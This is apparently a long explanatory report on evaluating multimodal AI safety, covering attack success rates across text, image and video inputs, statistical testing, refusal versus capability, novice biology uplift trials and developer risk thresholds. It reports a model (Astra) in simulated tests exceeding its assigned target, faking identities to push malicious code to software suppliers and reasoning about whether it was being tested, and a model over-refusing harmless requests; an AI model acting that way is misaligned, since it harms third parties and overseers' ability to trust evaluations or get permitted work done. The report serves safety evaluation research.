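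Misreading may also explain a difference between languages. When the danger was mainly in the image, the average ASR was 34.4% in English and Chinese and 31.7% in the other eight languages. When the danger was mainly in the text, the order reversed, with 44.1% in English and Chinese and 47.9% in the others. Shi and colleagues suggest that models have weaker safety training in the other languages but also read images in those languages less accurately, which would hide some of the weakness. The differences are small, but each pattern held for six of the seven model families.

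Averaged over all ten languages in the study, the attack success rate was 47.2% when the danger was mainly in the text and 32.3% when it was mainly in the image. In USB, by contrast, models were much safer when the text was risky than when only the image was. Both benchmarks used different requests for the two conditions, so neither result shows whether models handle danger worse in text or in images.

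### When seeing the image makes a model more cautious

Not every comparison finds that images weaken safety. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs conversations about everyday photographs with text versions that describe the same scenes. The user asks three questions in each conversation. In some harmful conversations the aim emerges gradually, while in others the user states it at the start and then asks questions that sound innocent. Each harmful conversation has a harmless counterpart.

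A judge model rated how well each model noticed and responded to the risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the photograph and text versions for three models. The two stronger models, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5, were more cautious with the photograph, whether the user stated the harmful aim at the start or it emerged gradually. LLaVA-7B was slightly more cautious with the photograph when the aim emerged gradually, but less cautious when the user stated it at the start.

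This is good evidence that an image doesn't always weaken a model's safety behaviour. A photograph of people near the edge of a cliff may make a danger easier to notice than a written description does. However, some of Claude Opus 4.5's extra caution was misplaced, because it was clearly less helpful when given the photograph in the harmless counterparts to conversations with a stated harmful aim.

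There is little evidence that stronger models handle images more safely, or that small models explain the poor results elsewhere, because the comparison covers only two strong models. The C-ASR of Gemini 3 Pro, another strong model, rose on Omni-SafetyBench from 6.8% with one form of input to 19.8% with two. The kind of danger may matter as much as the strength of the model. Many of the MTMCS-Bench conversations concern physical hazards in ordinary places, which a photograph shows clearly. It is much harder to tell from a photograph of a computer whether the user wants to break into it.

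### Perception, safety training or item design?

Failures of perception probably don't explain most of MiniCPM-o-2.6's gap between input types. Its C-ASR excludes requests that the model couldn't describe, yet it still rose by 47 points when part of the request was in an image.

There is similar evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Wang and colleagues shifted the model's internal vectors slightly along a refusal direction shared by all the input types. The model's average refusal rate on the combined requests rose from 78.9% to 92.4%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell only from 95.2% to 93.7%. The shift was the same for harmful and harmless requests, so the model must already have represented them differently. It had evidently extracted enough information from the harmful requests to refuse many more of them.

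Safety training on text probably carries over only partly to other inputs. Pan and colleagues tested this by training MiniCPM-o-2.6 further on four safety datasets, two with text alone and two with images. The table shows the resulting C-ASR.

| Training data | Text requests | Requests with an image of words |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.6% | 62.3% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% |
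| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% |

Text training helped with images, but training with images helped much more. The training method doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers used the same one for SPA-VL and the two text datasets. The model's general ability hardly changed, although a model can pass a test of general ability and still refuse harmless requests more often. These results also come from a single small model, and Hu and colleagues found that text training carried over to images much better in Qwen2-VL than in LLaVA.

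Item design is harder to rule out as a cause of these gaps. In AdvBench-Omni and CSR-Bench, the version with an image is less direct than the text version, so the tests measure the combined effect of adding an image and making the request less direct. But indirect wording can't explain every gap, because in V-DEAL, adding a video to explicit questions without rewording them more than doubled the average attack success rate. Video-SafetyBench's comparison of one frame with 64 also suggests that wording isn't the only cause.

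How much each explanation contributes probably differs between models. For the small open-source models, incomplete transfer of safety training is the best-supported explanation, and indirect wording probably adds to the gap. For the leading commercial models, there isn't enough matched evidence to say, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that the effect can be reversed.

### Sampling error in small categories

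Even well-matched items can give misleading results if there are too few of them. Omni-SafetyBench has only 54 malware requests, and Video-SafetyBench has 20 plainly worded requests about chemical weapons.

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 3 of 20 requests as text and 6 of 20 as video. The ASR doubles from 15% to 30%, but three answers account for the whole difference. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly with small samples, and for 3 out of 20 it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p̂* over *n* requests, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

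$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval is about 5% to 36% for 3 out of 20 and about 15% to 52% for 6 out of 20, so the true rates could be the same, or video could be several times as risky. If the percentages were the same with 200 requests each, the intervals would be about 11% to 21% and 24% to 37%, which don't overlap.

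The intervals account only for random variation in the tester's choice of requests. They don't account for the judge's errors, which don't shrink as the number of requests grows.

### Why matched items need a paired test

Calculating separate confidence intervals for text and video gives up the main advantage of matched items. Some requests are easier for a model to refuse than others, whatever the input type. A paired test removes this variation by using only the requests whose outcome differed between text and video.

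Suppose a tester sends 200 requests in both forms, and the model gives harmful help on 30 as text (15%) and 42 as video (21%). If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the difference is 6 points with a margin of error of about 7.5, so it could easily be due to chance. But the totals don't show how many of the same requests failed in both forms:

| | Many failures shared | Few failures shared |
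|---|---|---|
| Harmful in both forms | 28 | 10 |
| Harmful only as text | 2 | 20 |
| Harmful only as video | 14 | 32 |
| Harmful in neither form | 156 | 138 |

In the "many failures shared" column, 16 requests changed outcome, and 14 of them were harmful only as video. If the input type made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If *b* requests changed in one direction and *c* in the other, the probability is

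$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For a split of 2 to 14, this gives about 0.4%, which is strong evidence that video made a difference. For the split of 20 to 32 in the "few failures shared" column, it gives about 13%, which is weak evidence. The two cases have the same ASRs, so researchers should publish the number of requests that changed in each direction as well as the totals.

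Pairing doesn't make up for a very small sample. In the example with 20 requests, the evidence for a difference is strongest if all three requests that failed as text also failed as video, along with three others. Even then, if input type made no difference, there would be a 25% chance that all three mismatched results went the same way.

In AdvBench-Omni, the drop in refusals from about 97% to 79% is far too large to be due to chance with 520 requests. The difference between text with an image (78.9%) and text with video (74.2%) is less clear. If the two are treated as independent samples, the difference is 4.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5.1. A paired test might show that the refusal rate is reliably lower with video, but it would require the results for each request.

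Testers who make many comparisons are also likely to find some differences by chance. Omni-SafetyBench's 24 versions form 276 pairs. If input type had no effect and a tester used a 5% significance threshold, about 14 pairs would be expected to show a significant difference. Chance also partly determines which version gets each model's worst score. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results, or by repeating the worst version with new requests.

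## Relating refusal scores to capability and real harm

How dangerous a model is depends on whether it can do a hazardous task, as well as on its attack success rate (ASR):

| | Usually refuses (low ASR) | Often helps (high ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the task | Safe only while the refusals hold | Dangerous if users can act on the answers |
| Can't do the task | Little danger, even if the refusals fail | An alarming score, but the help seldom works |

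Mixtral, which answered chemistry questions in early 2024 but gave little detail, belongs in the bottom right. For hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra belongs in the top left. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra declined 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests that tried to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra fails less often, but because it is better at hacking, each failure could do more damage.

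A simple formula shows how these effects combine. Suppose *N* people ask a model for help with an attack. Let *a* be the ASR, *u* the uplift for those who get help, and *H* the average harm from one successful attack. Then

$$\text{extra harm} = N \times a \times u \times H$$

Suppose 10,000 people ask an older model for help with an attack, and it helps 40% of them, raising their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. That leads to about four extra successful attacks. If a newer model helps 10% of them but raises their chance by 1 percentage point, there will be about ten. The newer model does more harm despite its much lower ASR.

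Nobody can reliably estimate the values in this formula for weapons. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are scarce. People who get past a model's refusals may also be more persistent or skilled than average, so the uplift measured in ordinary volunteers may not apply to them.

### When users can remove the refusals

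The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Users can undo its refusal training, which moves a capable model from the left side of the table to the right. The developer can't recall or repair the copies. A published refusal rate therefore describes the model as released, and may be a poor guide to the version a determined user will run.

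*Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, with 12 other open-weight models. On BioTIER's high-risk biology requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. But all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The models differed much more in refusals, which users can remove, than in knowledge.

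Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. Reflection filtered Beam's training text for personal data and explicit material, and says it will add filters for individual harms. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the pathogen test, so the filtering evidently left a lot of relevant knowledge in place.

Reflection nevertheless rates Beam's effect on weapons risk as "Limited" because it considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds to that from comparable open models. This is reasonable for a single release, since comparable models would remain available online even if Reflection withheld Beam. However, each release raises the baseline for the next one, so many small increases could add up to a large one without any developer reporting a material change.

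### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is the main capability test in this area that uses images. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 (62%) require an image.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the correct ones. A random guess has about a 1 in 15 chance of being right with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. Guessing therefore helps much less than on an ordinary multiple-choice test such as WMDP-Chemistry.

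Reflection ran only the 107 questions without images. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%, then Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52%. Experts scored 21.1%.

The strict marking may make the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose a question has six statements, each judged independently. Someone who is right about 77% of statements would get all six right only 21% of the time, while someone who is right about 90% would do so 53% of the time. A model could therefore more than double the experts' score by being somewhat more reliable on each statement. That would still be impressive, but an expert score of 21% does not mean that experts misjudge four in five statements.

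None of these scores measures how well the models read laboratory images. A model that knows virology from text might still misread a photograph, so two models with the same text score could differ greatly on the other 172 questions. GLM-5.2 also refused at most 35.9% of BioTIER's high-risk requests, which seems to put it in the top right of the table for biology. However, a knowledge score is only weak evidence that it could guide a beginner.

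### Why a laboratory photograph may matter more than a protocol

A protocol describes what should happen in an experiment, and many are published in papers. Beginners often get stuck when something else happens. They may see that a dish of cells looks odd without knowing whether the cells are dying, contaminated or healthy, or which details to mention when asking for help. If they can upload a photograph, they don't need to describe the dish. A model that interprets the photograph correctly does part of what an experienced colleague at the bench would do.

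A photograph also leaves out information such as what the user did the day before and any contamination too small to see. A beginner may be unable to tell a good diagnosis from a wrong one stated confidently, and acting on a wrong one could waste days.

Refusal tests built around recognisable weapons don't cover troubleshooting an experiment from a photograph. A photograph of cells in a dish looks much the same whether it comes from a cancer laboratory or a weapons programme, and "what went wrong?" is an ordinary question. A model could refuse every request that includes a picture of a bomb and still help solve the problem holding up a dangerous project.

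### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

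The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Staff gave participants goals but no protocols, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each participant was in. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off.

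| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the estimated uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, which is easily explained by chance. The difference in growing cells was just short of statistical significance for all participants but significant for those who attended at least 35 sessions. The result for that subgroup is weaker evidence, because people may have dropped out for reasons connected with the help they were getting. The group with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

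So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the data are also compatible with a small disadvantage or a large benefit.

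Participants with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. People who did not finish the whole sequence may still have made useful progress, and some might have finished with more time.

### Did showing the models images help?

Participants could upload images to the models, and 60% did. Those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated odds of success were 0.95 times as high for each step up in image use (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52).

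Images may still have helped. Participants chose when to upload a picture, and those whose cells were dying had the most reason to do so. If struggling participants used images more, their worse results could have masked any benefit. A better test would randomly assign some participants to a text-only version of the same model.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach skills such as sterile technique and judging cell health better than written conversation does. This supports the idea that visual help matters in a laboratory, but the help came from watching other people work, not from a model interpreting the participants' own photographs.

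### What the trial leaves open about later models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, even GPT-5, which became available only on August 7, two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks, so the weak results are a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of uplift. The results don't establish how much a later model would help.

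The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. If these errors were the main obstacle, a model that avoided them could produce a sudden increase in success, but better answers would make less difference if the main obstacle was manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology software has reduced errors in sequence analysis since the trial, and that people may become better at getting useful answers from models. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

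The trial also differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the researchers split the work into separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to obtain the equipment and materials and connect the steps, which would lower their chance of success with or without a model. But a model might help with planning and buying, which the trial didn't test.

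A trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* used newer models but no laboratory. Twenty people without science degrees, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. An expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

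Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't establish this, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It is also unclear how reassuring the scores of zero are. An attack may need only one person to succeed, so the single score of 56 deserves more attention than either average. Twenty people are far too few to tell whether that score was a fluke.

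### How developers decide that a threshold has been reached

Developers run frontier capability assessments to determine whether their most capable models could increase risks to public safety (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments*). They compare the results with a written threshold, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Developers judge whether a model has reached the threshold by weighing many kinds of evidence rather than relying on a single score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal method for assessing weapons uplift.

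Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

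The wording of a threshold can affect whether a model is judged to have reached it. CB-2 used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Now a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to satisfy, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best scientists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, though it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

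A developer may also strengthen safeguards before it is sure a model needs them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 drew on ten kinds of evaluation, including uplift trials, expert testing and a virology test with images. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it released it with the stronger safeguards. This approach places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which makes sense when the tests are imprecise and a mistake could be catastrophic.

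OpenAI applied the same logic to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level based on internal tests and expert assessments. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because the level is defined by what a model can do, a better refusal rate wouldn't move Astra below the threshold.

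### AISI's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluates models' capabilities and safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, where other language models produced the responses to Astra's commands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes went beyond the assigned target and attacked the suppliers of open-source software. It invented identities and made legitimate contributions to win developers' trust, then tried to get malicious code accepted.

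Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. A refusal test can't detect this kind of danger because it measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and nobody had asked Astra to attack those suppliers.

Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave on a real network. AISI is running further experiments on this question.

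Images play a small part in these assessments, and none of them reports a test with video:

| Assessment | Main evidence | Part played by images |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Ten kinds of biology and weapons evaluation | One virology test |
| OpenAI, Astra's Critical level | Internal cyber tests and expert assessments | None in the definition |
| AISI, simulated attacks on Astra | Commands and actions in a simulated environment | None reported |
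| Reflection, Beam's biology rating | Knowledge, agent and refusal tests, and a 20-person trial | None, as Reflection left out the image questions |

This makes sense for hacking, which mostly involves code and commands, although an agent may also need to read a screen. The gap is more serious in biology, where interpreting photographs could be an important part of the uplift.

### What developers report about image safety

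Google's model cards, the short documents that accompany its models, compare each model's rate of unsafe answers with an earlier model's. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Model | Compared with | Text requests | Image requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1% | −2.3% |
| Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18% | −21.7% |
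| Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 points | 0.0 points |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a change of −0.33% on images for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

These figures show whether Google thinks a model has improved, but not how safe it is. A change of zero could mean that both models gave unsafe answers to 1% of the image requests, or to 30%. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, notes that Google gave no absolute numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro's policy tests. If the 21.7% improvement in Flash-Lite is a difference in percentage points, the older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, must have given unsafe answers to at least 21.7% of the image requests.

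Small changes can also cancel out over several releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports that the rate on text fell by 1.35 points, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that it then rose by 1.17 points. It fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the test stayed the same, the total improvement was about 0.6 points. The rate in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google describes as a slight regression.

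The image scores cover Google's content policies in general, so they don't measure how a model handles weapons-related content. The model cards for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have no separate safety score for video, although Gemini models accept video input.

OpenAI tests Astra with prohibited requests that combine text and images, and measures the share of safe responses. It reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a decline on hateful content that wasn't statistically significant. Like Google's image score, this test measures how the model responds to prohibited requests, not how well it could help with a photograph from a laboratory.

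### The dispute over public refusal benchmarks

Supporters of public benchmarks can argue that outsiders learn little from these company figures. OpenAI warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and test data change. With a public benchmark, anyone can send the same requests to models from different companies and inspect the answers. Another team could download Beam, for example, and check Reflection's BioTIER results.

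Refusal benchmarks are also quick. A tester can run one on the day a model comes out and repeat it after every update. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, spent eight weeks in the laboratory and published their results six months later, by which time newer models were available. For a hosted model whose users can't alter it, a refusal benchmark tests an important barrier between a harmful request and an answer.

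Critics reply that this convenience encourages people to measure the wrong thing. Developers can train on published requests, and even private tests become less informative over time. OpenAI introduced harder tests based on real conversations because models already scored so well on its standard ones. A perfect score on an easy benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will respond to unusual requests or persistent users.

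A refusal rate for single questions may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent. Beam refused most of BioTIER's high-risk requests but never refused in a separate test that asked agents to get dangerous DNA sequences past a supplier's safety screening. The tasks and grading differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw only the BioTIER score would probably expect at least a few refusals.

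A benchmark run on the model alone also doesn't measure how the finished product behaves. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra has tiered access to its cyber abilities, along with safeguards that may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Public benchmarks are therefore useful for comparing how willing models are to help and for spotting a model that has become less careful. They are much less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The evaluations behind Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 don't include refusal rates, and OpenAI based Astra's Critical designation on capability. Reflection counts refusals as part of its evidence that Beam adds little biological risk, but this is hard to justify because users can remove the model's refusals.
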